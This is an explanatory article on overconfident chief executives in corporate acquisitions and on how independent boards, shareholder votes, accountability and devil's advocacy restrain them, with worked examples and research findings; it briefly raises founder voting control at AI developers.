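# Whether strong boards and investor monitoring curb overconfident chief executives, and what founder control removes at AI developers

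## Overconfident chief executives and who can check them

The chief executive officer (CEO) of a large company makes its biggest decisions, such as which rival to buy and how much to pay. CEO overconfidence means sincerely overestimating the returns on such decisions or underestimating their risks. Older studies call it hubris. Finance researchers have looked for it mostly in acquisitions, because an acquisition has a date, a price and a stock market reaction, and because the buyer's shareholders often lose money. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) cites an earlier estimate that these shareholders lost over $220 billion around the announcement of US merger bids between 1980 and 2001.

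Directors and investors at a listed company can stop a bad bet or punish the chief executive who made it. Attentive investors and boards with a majority of outsiders appear to reduce what overconfident chief executives cost shareholders, though the evidence is firmer on the direction of the effect than on its size. A founder who holds most of the votes can disable several of these checks at once, and founders hold most of the votes at some companies that build advanced AI, including Meta and Alphabet. Other AI developers have trusts or foundations that fill part of the gap, but these have little track record so far.

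Almost all the evidence concerns losses to shareholders, but the worry about AI includes harm to people who own no shares. A board that is good at refusing overpriced acquisitions may not be especially good at preventing that harm. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* also points out that overconfidence can be desirable when a company has valuable but risky investments to make in new technology, so companies would not want to get rid of all their confident people.

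### Overpaying in good faith

Economists long had a less charitable explanation than overconfidence for bad acquisitions, which is that CEOs make them to benefit themselves. Knowledge at Wharton's *CEO Overconfidence and the Urge to Merge* summarizes the argument that running a bigger company brings a CEO more pay and more press. This is an agency problem, in which a manager knowingly benefits at shareholders' expense.

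In 1986 the finance scholar Richard Roll proposed, in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, that a bidder could overpay without any such motive. His argument draws on the winner's curse. Suppose a company is worth $100 million to any buyer, and five bidders value it at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. Their average estimate is right, but in an open auction the price climbs until the second most optimistic bidder drops out at $110 million. The winner, who sincerely believes the company is worth $120 million, has overpaid by $10 million. A careful bidder knows that winning is a sign of having guessed too high and bids lower to allow for it, while an overconfident bidder sees no need to. Two direct tests in *The Hubris Hypothesis* (2017) strongly supported the existence of such overbidding.

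Malmendier and Tate (2004), in a working-paper version of their study, built a small model of how an overconfident CEO decides whether to acquire another company. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an acquirer is worth $1,000 million and its target $100 million, and combining them would waste $10 million. The CEO mistakenly expects $25 million of extra gains, and so sees a $15 million profit. If the company has $100 million in cash, the CEO buys the target, and the shareholders lose $10 million.

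Now suppose the company has no cash and must pay in its own shares. The CEO also believes the company is worth $1,200 million, which is $200 million more than its market value. At market prices, the target's owners would want about 9.2% of the merged business. The CEO thinks that stake is worth nearly $21 million more than the target. This exceeds the $15 million profit the CEO imagines the merger would bring, so the CEO rejects the deal. In symbols, the CEO goes ahead when e + ê > s(u + ê), where e is the true gain from the merger (minus $10 million), ê is the imagined extra gain ($25 million), u is the supposed undervaluation ($200 million) and s is the fraction of the merged company that the target's owners receive.

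So overconfident CEOs don't always make more acquisitions, but they do so most reliably when their company has plenty of its own money to spend. Having to raise money outside can restrain them because they are reluctant to issue shares, but that reluctance can also make them pass up good deals.

The remedy for bad acquisitions depends on whether the CEO is acting selfishly or making an honest mistake. When the problem is selfishness, which economists call an agency problem, the usual remedy is to pay CEOs in shares and options so that they lose money on a bad acquisition. But overconfident CEOs expect the acquisition to make their shares worth more. Malmendier and Tate concluded that standard incentive contracts are unlikely to correct such decisions, and that independent directors may need to take a more active part in assessing projects.

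### What overconfidence costs shareholders

Malmendier and Tate's main test covered 394 large US companies from 1980 to 1994. They classified a CEO as overconfident if he or she had kept stock options when a cautious person would have cashed them in. Overconfident CEOs completed at least one sizeable acquisition in 108 of their 662 years in the data (about 16%), while other CEOs did so in 343 of 3,249 years (about 11%). An overconfident CEO's odds of acquiring were therefore 1.65 times as high (0.195 against 0.118). The gap was larger for acquisitions outside the company's own industry, which many earlier studies had linked to lost value, than for those within it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

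Investors also liked these CEOs' deals less. The standard measure is the announcement return, which is the change in the acquirer's share price around the announcement, net of the market's movement. Over three days, it averaged −0.90% for overconfident CEOs and −0.12% for the rest. The gap widened from 0.78 to 1.12 percentage points after adjusting for factors such as the method of payment and board size. Other CEOs' cash bids had an average return of 0.70%, while overconfident CEOs' bids had negative average returns whether they paid in cash or in shares.

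Each bid by an overconfident CEO cost the acquirer's shareholders an average of $7.7 million more than a bid by another CEO. Overconfident CEOs made up about a tenth of the total but accounted for $2.15 billion of the $4.39 billion that acquiring shareholders lost over the period. The loss per bid is modest for companies of this size. These estimates come from three days of trading, so they reflect what investors expected of a deal rather than how it turned out. Some of the money also went to the target's shareholders, who gain when a buyer overpays. The figures exclude harm to anyone other than shareholders.

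Overconfidence shows up in investment as well as acquisitions. In a 2005 study summarised in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020), Malmendier and Tate found that investment by companies with overconfident CEOs was significantly more sensitive to cash flow. This fits the model, in which a CEO who thinks outside funding is overpriced invests when the company has plenty of its own cash and holds back when it is short. Kaplan and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller, later sample.

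### How researchers identify overconfident CEOs

Researchers cannot observe a CEO's beliefs directly, so they infer them, most often from stock options. An option gives the CEO the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. CEOs cannot sell these options, and their jobs already tie them to the company's fortunes, so a cautious CEO cashes in once the share price has risen far enough. Malmendier and Tate's option-based measure classifies CEOs as overconfident if they at least once kept an option into its final year when the shares stood at least 40% above the fixed price. Its main weakness is that CEOs may keep options for other reasons. Kaplan and colleagues mention tax deferral, private hedges against a fall in the share price, accurate inside knowledge and boards that forbid cashing in; Kolasinski and Li (2011), in *Can strong boards and trading experience help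 CEOs make better decisions?*, add procrastination. On average, the CEOs who kept their options gained no more than if they had cashed in a year earlier and bought the stock index, which counts against inside knowledge. More than 68% of them had made other trades in their own holdings in the previous two years, which counts against procrastination. Kaplan and colleagues also had assessors' ratings, from four-hour interviews, of 67 people who later ran listed companies. The nine whom the option measure flags had scored lower on listening and on openness to criticism, but nine is a small sample, and researchers studying the 2002 US board reforms still dispute the measure.

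Kolasinski and Li looked instead at CEOs who bought their own company's shares on the open market. They class a CEO as overconfident in a given year if that CEO's purchases over the next two years lose money on average, after subtracting the return on companies of similar size. Buying is deliberate, so procrastination can't explain it, and the records cover nearly every listed US company from 1986 to 2006. But a sensible purchase can lose money because of an unforeseeable lawsuit or fire, and the method counts it as a misjudgement. The method also relies on hindsight and misses CEOs who neither buy nor sell. One comparison suggests that it picks up more than bad luck, though. CEOs whose purchases made money were also keen acquirers, but investors did not mark down their deals as they did those of CEOs whose later purchases lost money.

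The remaining method of identifying overconfident CEOs uses press coverage. Malmendier and Tate searched five business publications for articles that called a CEO "confident" or "optimistic", and compared the count with articles that used words such as "cautious", "frugal" or "steady". The Wall Street Journal, for example, described Wayne Huizenga, who made seven acquisitions in seven years at the video-rental chain Blockbuster, as "ebullient in his optimism". Press coverage is flawed evidence because acquisitions can change it. Journalists may call a CEO confident because of the deal, or the CEO may act confident to sell it. In 55% of the "confident" articles, the CEO was the one expressing the confidence. Malmendier and Tate therefore counted only articles from before the year of a CEO's first acquisition. CEOs portrayed as confident still had 1.8 times the odds of making that first acquisition,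 or 2.5 times after adjustment for age, education and job titles.

The press and option measures have a correlation of only about 0.1, so they must often classify the same chief executive differently. It is reassuring that both link overconfidence to more acquisitions. A finding based on only one of the measures is less reliable than one that holds under both.

### Who can stop a bad decision

The board of directors is closest to the decision. It can approve or refuse a large acquisition, ask for another valuation and, as a last resort, dismiss the CEO. Independent directors, who have no job at the company and no material business tie to it, have less to lose by disagreeing with the CEO. But they usually work from information that the CEO's staff prepared, which is a real handicap when the CEO fully believes it. Kolasinski and Li nonetheless report that boards with an independent majority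 and not too many members restrain overconfident acquirers.

Investor monitoring is the pressure shareholders can apply from outside the company through votes, private talks with management, public campaigns, lawsuits and the sale of their shares. Votes matter most, because shareholders elect the directors and sometimes have to approve a deal. When an activist fund campaigns, it is usually trying to win those votes or threatening to. Lawsuits come later, for instance when investors bought shares because of forecasts that proved misleading. Shareholders can sell without anyone's cooperation, but selling alone does little to stop a determined CEO. Malmendier and Tate observed in another 2004 draft that the market reacts negatively to overconfident CEOs' bids, but that this rarely prevents the merger. A CEO who already thinks the market undervalues the company sees a falling share price as further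 undervaluation.

A low share price, however, attracts outsiders who think they could run the company better. A hostile bidder bypasses management with a tender offer, an offer to buy shares directly from their holders at a premium. The legal scholar Gilson calls it the principal means of forcing managers out, and notes that they often resist. The possibility of such a bid may somewhat restrain a CEO who wants to keep the job, even if no bid ever comes.

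These checks also act at different times. A board can refuse a deal before the company spends any money, while a lawsuit or a hostile bid generally follows the damage. That delay may be tolerable when the damage is an overpriced acquisition, but it is much less so when the harm falls on outsiders and nobody can reverse it.

### How dual-class shares concentrate votes

Most of these checks depend on shareholder votes, and an ordinary share carries one vote. In a company with dual-class shares, one class, usually held by founders, carries more votes per share than the class sold to the public. Ten votes to one is a common ratio.

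Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 20 with ten votes each, and the public owns 80 with one vote each. The founder then has 200 of the 280 votes, or about 71%, but only 20% of the company's economic value. This 51-point gap is called the wedge. Because one holder has over half the votes, the company is also a controlled company, and stock exchange rules let it skip some of the requirements for independent directors.

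| | Founder | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 20 | 80 |
| Votes per share | 10 | 1 |
| Total votes | 200 | 80 |
| Share of votes | 71% | 29% |

With one vote per share, the other shareholders could outvote this founder four to one. Under the dual-class structure, the founder's choice of directors wins even if every other shareholder votes against it. Directors who want to dismiss the founder as CEO know that the founder can replace them. A hostile bidder who bought every share the public owns would hold four-fifths of the company's value but only 29% of the votes. Shareholders can still sell their shares or sue, and investors can refuse to lend the company money or buy new shares.

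The founder's own 20% stake offers little protection against overconfidence. It would give a self-serving founder some reason to avoid a wasteful acquisition, but an overconfident founder expects to profit from the deal along with the other shareholders. The founder could also keep control with a smaller stake. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and convert to one-vote shares when sold, as they usually do, the founder could sell down from 20% of the company's shares to just over 9% and still hold a majority of the votes.

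## Theory and experiments on correcting an honest misjudgement

Paying chief executives in shares doesn't cure overconfidence. The cash deal in the earlier example loses $10 million, but the CEO expects it to earn $15 million. A CEO who owns 1% of the company therefore expects to gain $150,000 and in fact loses $100,000. If the company raises that stake to 5%, the actual loss grows to $500,000, but the expected gain grows to $750,000, so the CEO has five times as much reason to go ahead.

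The same pay affects a CEO who knows the deal is bad differently. Suppose this CEO would gain $300,000 in extra salary and prestige from running a bigger company. With a 1% stake, the deal costs the CEO $100,000 in share value, so the CEO still comes out $200,000 ahead. With a 5% stake, it costs $500,000, and the CEO drops it. A larger stake also carries more risk, which makes a cautious person hesitate, but an overconfident CEO tends to underestimate that risk too.

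Correcting a CEO's honest misjudgement of a deal takes someone who judges it differently. That person may persuade the CEO, or may have the authority to refuse the deal. Economists have mostly modelled refusal, while psychologists have mostly tested persuasion, which works less often than one might hope.

### Why a good board may choose an overconfident CEO

Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, modelled a board that acts purely in shareholders' interests. In their model, the board is more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a rational one, even though the overconfident manager sometimes makes investments that destroy value.

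The argument starts with the contest to become CEO. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten equally able managers compete for the job. Eight of them choose a safe project that earns $5 million. The other two are overconfident, underestimate the risks and each choose a project that earns $10 million half the time and loses $2 million the other half. Its average return of $4 million is worse than the safe project's. But there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two succeeds and has the best record in the company, so overconfident managers get the job three times out of four despite being a fifth of the candidates. The board chooses this way because it sees each manager's results but not the risks behind them, and good results are usually some evidence of ability.

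The new CEO then chooses investments. A risk-averse CEO has so much at stake in one company that they turn down some projects shareholders would want, and a little overconfidence can offset that caution.

Suppose a company has seven possible projects, with true expected gains of $4, $3, $2 and $1 million and expected losses of $1, $2 and $3 million. Because taking on a project is personally risky for the CEO, he or she accepts only those expected to gain at least $3 million by his or her own estimate.

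| CEO's overestimate of each project | Projects accepted | True total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $7 million |
| $2 million | 4 | $10 million |
| $4 million | 5 | $9 million |
| $6 million | 7 | $4 million |

The company does best when the CEO overestimates each project by $2 million, because the error roughly cancels the CEO's caution. If the overestimate is $6 million, shareholders would be better off with the timid CEO. This example illustrates Goel and Thakor's result that overconfidence raises a company's value up to a point and then lowers it.

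They add that overconfidence affects value differently from a greater tolerance for risk. In the example, a clear-sighted CEO who didn't mind risk at all would accept the four good projects, earn $10 million and reject the other three as losses. An overconfident CEO would go on to accept losing projects as well.

Overconfident CEOs in the model also spend too little on gathering information. For example, suppose a deal will either gain or lose $10 million, with a 60% chance of success, and a thorough investigation would reveal which. Without the investigation, a CEO who knows the odds would go ahead and lose $10 million four times in ten, so the investigation is worth $4 million. A CEO who puts the chance of success at 90% thinks it is worth only $1 million. If it costs $2 million, the CEO with the accurate estimate orders it and the overconfident CEO skips it. Overconfidence therefore distorts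 how the CEO reads the evidence and also leaves less evidence for everyone else.

In Goel and Thakor's model, the board fires very diffident CEOs, who pass up good projects, and very overconfident ones, who accept bad projects. It keeps moderately overconfident CEOs because they are good for shareholders. To do this in practice, a board would need to infer a CEO's confidence from a few decisions and noisy results, and have the power to dismiss the CEO.

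Goel and Thakor also made a testable prediction about the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made chief executives personally certify their company's accounts. (SOX refers to both the act and the stock exchange rules of the same period that required majority-independent boards.) They predicted that investors would receive more precise information and companies would invest less in projects. In the table above, lower investment would help shareholders of the company whose CEO accepts all seven projects but hurt those of the company whose CEO accepts only two.

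All this is theory, and it assumes that CEOs would otherwise be more cautious than shareholders want. That is plausible for a salaried manager who has risen through the ranks, but less obviously true of a founder who is already rich. If such a founder is not too cautious, there is less caution for overconfidence to offset. Founders also aren't promoted into the job, although the market for start-ups may select them in a similar way, since the founders who end up running large companies are those who took long odds and won.

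### What a CEO tells a tough board

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira examined how directors' reliance on the CEO for information affects how independent a board should be. Directors in countries such as the United States both advise and monitor the CEO. A CEO who shares information freely gets better advice, but the same information helps directors see when to intervene. A CEO who wants to keep control therefore has a reason to withhold some of it, especially from a more independent board. Shareholders may do better with a friendlier board that intervenes less, because the CEO will share more information with it.

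Adams and Ferreira assume only that the CEO likes to be in charge, and an overconfident CEO may want control for honourable reasons. A CEO who is sure that an acquisition is a bargain will see a sceptical director as an obstacle to the shareholders' interests. The CEO might then stress the favourable forecasts and leave the doubtful ones in an appendix, without feeling that this deceives anyone.

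Stricter disclosure rules would help if a CEO hid a bad valuation, but they would do little about the problem Goel and Thakor's model raises, which is a CEO who never ordered a valuation. In that case the directors would have to commission their own analysis from people who don't report to the CEO.

Adams and Ferreira's paper presents one of a group of theories that, as Wintoki (2019) notes, imply that the benefits and drawbacks of monitoring vary significantly between companies. If these theories are right, a single rule on board independence will suit some companies and harm others.

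### How accurate a board has to be

A simple example shows how much depends on the quality of the board's judgement. Suppose a CEO proposes ten deals. Four would each gain the company $2 million, and six would each lose it $2 million. The CEO expects all ten to make money. If the board doesn't intervene, the company does all ten and loses $4 million.

Now suppose the board must approve each deal and judges correctly 75% of the time. On average, it approves three of the four good deals, gaining $6 million, and one and a half of the six bad ones, losing $3 million. The company gains $3 million overall, $7 million better than without the board.

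If the CEO controls what the directors see, they may judge deals no better than a coin toss. They then approve two good deals and three bad ones, and the company loses $2 million. This is better than losing $4 million, but only because rejecting deals at random helps when most of them are bad. If the directors had understood how little they knew, they could have rejected every deal and the company would have lost nothing.

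Monitoring can also cost the company money. If eight of the ten deals are good and two are bad, the company gains $12 million under an unchecked CEO. With the board that is right 75% of the time, it gains $11 million, because the board blocks on average two good deals and one and a half bad ones.

| Deals proposed | No board check | Board right 75% of the time | Board right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
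| 4 good, 6 bad | −$4 million | +$3 million | −$2 million |
| 8 good, 2 bad | +$12 million | +$11 million | +$6 million |

Let g be the share of proposed deals that are good and p the board's chance of judging any deal correctly. For each proposal, the board blocks a bad deal with probability (1 − g)p and a good one with probability g(1 − p). If a good deal gains as much as a bad one loses, the board's check helps on average when (1 − g)p is larger than g(1 − p), which simplifies to p > g. The board therefore has to be right more often than the CEO's proposals are good, which means more than 40% of the time in the first case and more than 80% in the second.

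This gives some support to the idea that boards should watch some CEOs more closely than others. A board with middling judgement helps when the CEO is badly overconfident but gets in the way of a good one. Directors must first work out which kind they have, which is hard because a few successful gambles can make an overconfident CEO look like a good one.

The rule changes when a bad decision loses much more than a good one gains. If each bad deal loses $20 million, the company whose CEO makes eight good deals and two bad ones loses $24 million overall without a check, but gains $2 million with a board that judges 75% of deals correctly. The potential damage matters as much as the CEO's usual record, which is important when a decision could hurt people outside the company. If the extra $18 million of each loss fell on outsiders, a board that counted only shareholders' money would still see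 the original gains of $12 million without a check and $11 million with one, and would conclude that checking wasn't worthwhile.

The example leaves out deterrence, which is a large part of how monitoring restrains a dishonest manager. A CEO who knows a deal is bad may not propose it to an alert board. An overconfident CEO doesn't know which of their proposals are bad, so the board has to catch each one.

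### When having to explain a decision improves it

Refusal would matter less if a board could get the CEO to think more clearly in the first place. Psychologists have studied this as accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's views to someone else. Among other things, they measure calibration, or how well people's confidence matches their success. When well-calibrated people say they are 80% sure, they are right about 80% of the time.

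*Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) reports the most encouraging experiment. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items on a personality questionnaire, then predicted those people's answers to further items and stated their confidence in each prediction. Participants who expected to justify their predictions made more accurate ones and had more realistic confidence in them. They had thought about the test-takers in more complex ways, noticing inconsistencies, and this accounted for both improvements.

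A later experiment, reported in *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, had more mixed results. Ruscio had 112 people make the kind of forecasts that clinicians make about patients. Accountability improved their confidence judgements under some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy. Better-matched confidence would still be useful to a company, because a CEO who realised that a deal was a gamble might order another valuation or offer less, even without being any better at spotting good targets.

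Other researchers have found that accountability makes people's judgement worse. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock tried to explain the conflicting results, and *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) gave an updated summary of the evidence for intelligence agencies. It lists studies in which accountable people were better calibrated, flattered themselves less and took contrary evidence more seriously. In other studies, accountable people became more defensive, put more resources into failing projects and avoided risk too indiscriminately.

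How accountability affects people's thinking depends on whom they have to answer to and whether they have already made up their minds. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested both factors with 325 participants, who gave their opinions on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they didn't know. Some wrote down their thoughts before committing to an opinion and others afterwards. Coders rated the complexity of those thoughts on a seven-point scale, giving low scores for seeing one side of the question and high scores for weighing several considerations and connecting them.

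Participants who knew their partner's politics shifted their own opinions towards the partner's. Those who didn't know, and who hadn't yet taken a position, thought more flexibly and tried to anticipate objections. Once people had committed to a position, they spent most of their effort justifying it.

A CEO who brings an acquisition to the board has usually reached that last stage. He or she has chosen the target, negotiated for months and perhaps told the other company's chief executive that the deal will happen. The CEO also knows the directors well enough to guess what each will say. Accountability improves thinking least under these conditions.

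Pressure from a board may even make an honest misjudgement worse. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which Fox and Staw had participants decide how much to invest in a failing policy. Participants who had little job security and had to answer to a sceptical board of directors were the most likely to commit more resources. The threat of dismissal gives directors their power over an overconfident CEO, but it can also make the CEO cling to the original plan. A board in that position needs to be ready to overrule the CEO, because argument alone may backfire.

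Asking questions earlier can partly avoid this problem. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people expect questions from an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have said or done before. A board could get closer to these conditions by discussing possible acquisitions before the CEO has picked one, or by having an outside expert whom the CEO hasn't met question the plan early on. However, most CEOs know their directors well, and a board can't do much about that.

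Accountability can also lead people to pay attention to the wrong things. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, had 160 undergraduates make predictions about people from short descriptions. In one task, they estimated the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read irrelevant details, such as how often the student played tennis. These details pulled predictions towards the average, more strongly among participants who expected to justify their answers. Those participants also responded more to additional useful evidence, so caution alone doesn't explain their predictions. They used more information, both useful and irrelevant, but were no better at telling the two apart.

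Directors are also accountable to shareholders and courts, and they receive long briefing papers before a big decision. A few facts, such as the price and the realistic savings, may settle whether an acquisition makes sense. A conscientious director who gives some weight to everything in the papers could end up with a less clear view than one who concentrates on those facts.

### Judging the reasoning or the result

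Boards can hold a CEO to account for how he or she reached a decision, or for how it turned out. Tetlock and Mellers call these process accountability and outcome accountability. Results depend partly on luck, and people who answer only for results may respond to a forecast that starts to go wrong by defending it, insisting that they were right but early. They may also manipulate the figures. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses required earnings to rise every year, shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to meet that requirement.

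An experiment by Pitesa and Thau, summarised in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, had a similar result. Participants made simulated investments on behalf of someone else. They made fewer risky choices that were likely to profit themselves at the other person's expense when they expected to explain their reasoning than when they expected to explain the outcome. But these were selfish choices, so the experiment is better evidence about agency problems than about overconfidence.

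Judging the process can also become a paperwork exercise. A CEO can commission a consultant's report and fill in a risk register while remaining just as sure of the answer. Tetlock and Mellers warn that people may put their effort into looking rigorous, and that reviewers who think alike may let errors through.

Outcome accountability looks better in longer studies. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) followed more than a thousand forecasters through a ten-month tournament. Those who had to answer for their forecasts did better than those who didn't, and answering for accuracy improved accuracy more than answering for method did. But forecasters in a tournament get frequent, clear feedback, whereas a CEO may make three large acquisitions in a career and wait years to learn whether each one worked, with plenty of other explanations available if it didn't. Sharon,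 Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, described earlier research comparing the two kinds of accountability as scant and inconclusive.

### Devil's advocates

A board can appoint a devil's advocate to criticise the assumptions behind a CEO's plan, instead of asking the CEO to justify it. The devil's advocate does not have to offer an alternative. In a related technique, dialectical inquiry, a second group builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. Researchers usually compare these methods with an ordinary expert recommendation or with a discussion that aims for consensus.

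Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk also conclude from past research that both techniques help groups do better than they would with an unchallenged expert.

The largest collection of this evidence, *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019), covers 52 studies from five decades. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while the case studies inside organisations support dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students, whereas the case studies used practising managers, who had real leaders in the room and plans they cared about. So it is hard to know whether the results differ because of the techniques or the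 settings.

Criticism helps most when different people hold different pieces of the relevant information. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment in which no team member had all the facts needed to find the best option. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that talked freely, but they had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit shrinks when the crucial facts are more widely scattered. This is a concern for boards because junior staff who never meet a director often hold the crucial facts about an acquisition.

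De Dreu and Weingart also describe research in which teams made better decisions when their members really disagreed before the discussion began. This advantage quickly disappeared as conflict became intense. An independent director who has doubts may therefore be more useful than a colleague assigned to act as critic, provided that the two sides can still listen to each other. A confident CEO can also easily dismiss an appointed critic, since everyone knows that the critic was asked to object.

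### From students to directors

*Do the Right Thing* (1999) describes an experiment in which account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability didn't always lead them to rely on the most accurate information, and they sometimes favoured whatever the people they answered to would accept. The overall pattern differed considerably from earlier laboratory findings.

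This suggests that a CEO will think about what the board is likely to ask. If directors represent shareholders, the CEO will prepare for questions about price and profit, and may give little thought to possible harm to customers or the public unless somebody on the board is known to care about it.

At least one study has tested devil's advocacy on people closer to the boardroom. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared the techniques using fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic plans over more than one session. Fjermestad cites earlier work by Schweiger and others as showing that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry can improve decisions. However, middle managers in a study are not running a company, and their reputations do not depend on the plan.

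In Goel and Thakor's model, promotion favours the overconfident. If that is right, CEOs are an unusual group, and a method that reduces overconfidence in the average undergraduate may do little for them. CEOs have also had years of success to confirm their view of themselves, while an undergraduate predicting a stranger's answers to a questionnaire has no such history and no reason to care which answer is right.

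Most of the accountability experiments also lasted a single session and used tasks with a known correct answer, as *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* points out. A board may argue with the same CEO for ten years, which could teach directors where the CEO tends to go wrong or could wear them down. The CEO may influence who stays on the board and knows far more about the business than the directors do. Students who play the critic face none of these conditions. Fjermestad found that the experiments left out leadership, so they can't show what happens when the person under criticism is the most powerful person in the group.

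The experiments show that well-timed questions can reduce overconfidence and that an assigned critic can improve a group's decision. They don't show how much money either would save shareholders, or whether either would prevent harm to anyone else. They also test only whether a challenge improves people's thinking, whereas a real board can vote a deal down without convincing the CEO.

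## Comparisons across companies: board independence and acquisitions

Researchers test whether real boards save shareholders money by comparing what overconfident CEOs do at companies with different kinds of board. Boards with many outsiders mostly do better in these comparisons, but several features that ought to matter have no measurable effect. Companies also choose their boards for reasons that can distort the comparison.

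### Paying too much

A buyer usually has to pay a premium over the target's market price. If the target's shares are worth $1 billion, raising the premium from 40% to 50% gives its shareholders another $100 million. Hietala, Kaplan and Robinson (2003), in *What is the Price of Hubris?*, estimated that the media company Viacom overpaid by more than $2 billion in the 1994 contest for Paramount. They could not tell whether overconfidence, private benefits to Viacom's managers or both caused the overpayment.

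Hayward and Hambrick (1997), in *Explaining the premiums paid for large acquisitions*, tested four indicators of CEO hubris in 106 large deals: the acquirer's recent performance, recent press praise for its CEO, a measure of the CEO's self-importance, and a combination of all three. Each was associated with higher premiums. The association was stronger when company insiders held a high proportion of the board seats and when the CEO also chaired the board. Acquirers' shareholders lost money on average, and lost more when hubris and premiums were higher.

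This is what one would expect if outside directors push back on price. A board unwilling to veto a deal can still set a maximum price. But the indicators are ambiguous, because a company with good results and an admired CEO may be better at running what it buys and so able to pay more. The shareholder losses are evidence against that explanation. The press indicator also looks less reliable than it did in 1997. *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums* (2016) reports that celebrity CEOs tended to pay smaller premiums, but paid higher ones when their company's earlier results had departed from the industry average.

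A selfish CEO who wants to run a bigger company would also overpay for acquisitions, and outside directors are supposed to prevent that too. Freeman News' *CEOs' zeal for acquisitions flags when their own money is at stake* (2010) describes research on about 13,500 acquisitions by US companies between 1996 and 2007. The researchers checked what CEOs did with their own shares and options in the quarter after each deal, and conceded that some scholars might interpret the results as opportunism. Studying CEOs who back their beliefs with their own money helps show whether boards correct honest mistakes.

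### Fewer deals under stronger boards

Kolasinski and Li did this with their measure based on CEOs' money-losing purchases of company shares. They judged each purchase over 180 days, because US law makes insiders give up profits on shares they resell sooner. A CEO who knew the company was making bad acquisitions would have little reason to buy its shares. Only 7.6% of the company-years in their board data had an overconfident CEO by this measure, so the typical CEO could be as calculating as the Freeman research suggests.

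*Can Strong Boards and Trading Their Own Firm's Stock Help CEOs Make Better Decisions?* was published in 2013, and the figures here come from the 2011 draft. The draft has board data for 15,204 company-years between 1996 and 2006, drawn from the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies. It defines a strong board as one with 4 to 12 directors, most of them outsiders. The size limit reflects earlier research in which outside directors had more power on smaller boards. Nearly three-quarters of the company-years had a strong board.

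Having an overconfident CEO multiplied the odds of an acquisition by 1.50 at companies without a strong board and by 1.11 at companies with one. For acquisitions outside the company's own industry (diversifying acquisitions), the multipliers were 2.24 and 1.49. The table also converts these multipliers into yearly chances, starting from the sample averages of 27% for any acquisition and 11% for a diversifying one.

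| | Without a strong board | With a strong board |
|---|---|---|
| Any acquisition: odds multiplied by | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Approximate chance in a year | 36% | 29% |
| Diversifying acquisition: odds multiplied by | 2.24 | 1.49 |
| Approximate chance in a year | 22% | 16% |

The result for all acquisitions is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.051), while the result for diversifying acquisitions is significant. Kolasinski and Li had expected a larger effect on diversifying deals because earlier work tied those more closely to overconfidence. The estimate for diversifying deals is larger, but the difference between the two estimates is well within their margins of error.

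In this sample, returns over the five days around the announcement were about 1.5 percentage points lower on overconfident CEOs' deals than on other deals. For a company worth $4 billion, that is $60 million. According to the table, a strong board prevents acquisitions in roughly one of every fifteen years under an overconfident CEO, a worthwhile but modest saving of about $4 million a year, or 0.1% of the company's value. The true figure could be much smaller, because the shortfall was only 0.4 points across all listed companies, or much larger for a company whose board stops one disastrous purchase.

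### Telling CEOs apart, but perhaps not deals

Strong boards did not measurably restrain the CEOs whose share purchases went on to make money, whom Kolasinski and Li called justifiably confident.

This comparison matters because the main result has other possible explanations. Strong boards might slow every CEO down, or companies with strong boards might have less appetite for acquisitions. In either case, the justifiably confident CEOs would also have made fewer acquisitions. A board that restrains only the CEOs with poor judgement is much more valuable than one that restrains every CEO. Directors couldn't have known how a CEO's share purchases would turn out, so they must have judged the CEO's confidence some other way. Kolasinski and Li presume that directors can observe a CEO's state of mind more directly, which is plausible because directors regularly meet with the CEO.

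However, a nearly significant effect in one group and none in the other does not establish that the groups differ. If the published estimates are independent, the difference between the groups is about 1.9 standard errors for all acquisitions and 1.6 for diversifying ones, both below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96.

Kolasinski and Li also found no evidence that strong boards improved investors' reactions to the deals that overconfident CEOs did make. In the earlier example of four good deals and six bad ones, two-thirds of the deals that go ahead are good if the board judges each deal correctly 75% of the time, but only 40% are good if it refuses deals at random. The finding looks more like random refusal. Directors seem to have recognised which CEOs to hold back, but not which of those CEOs' deals to block.

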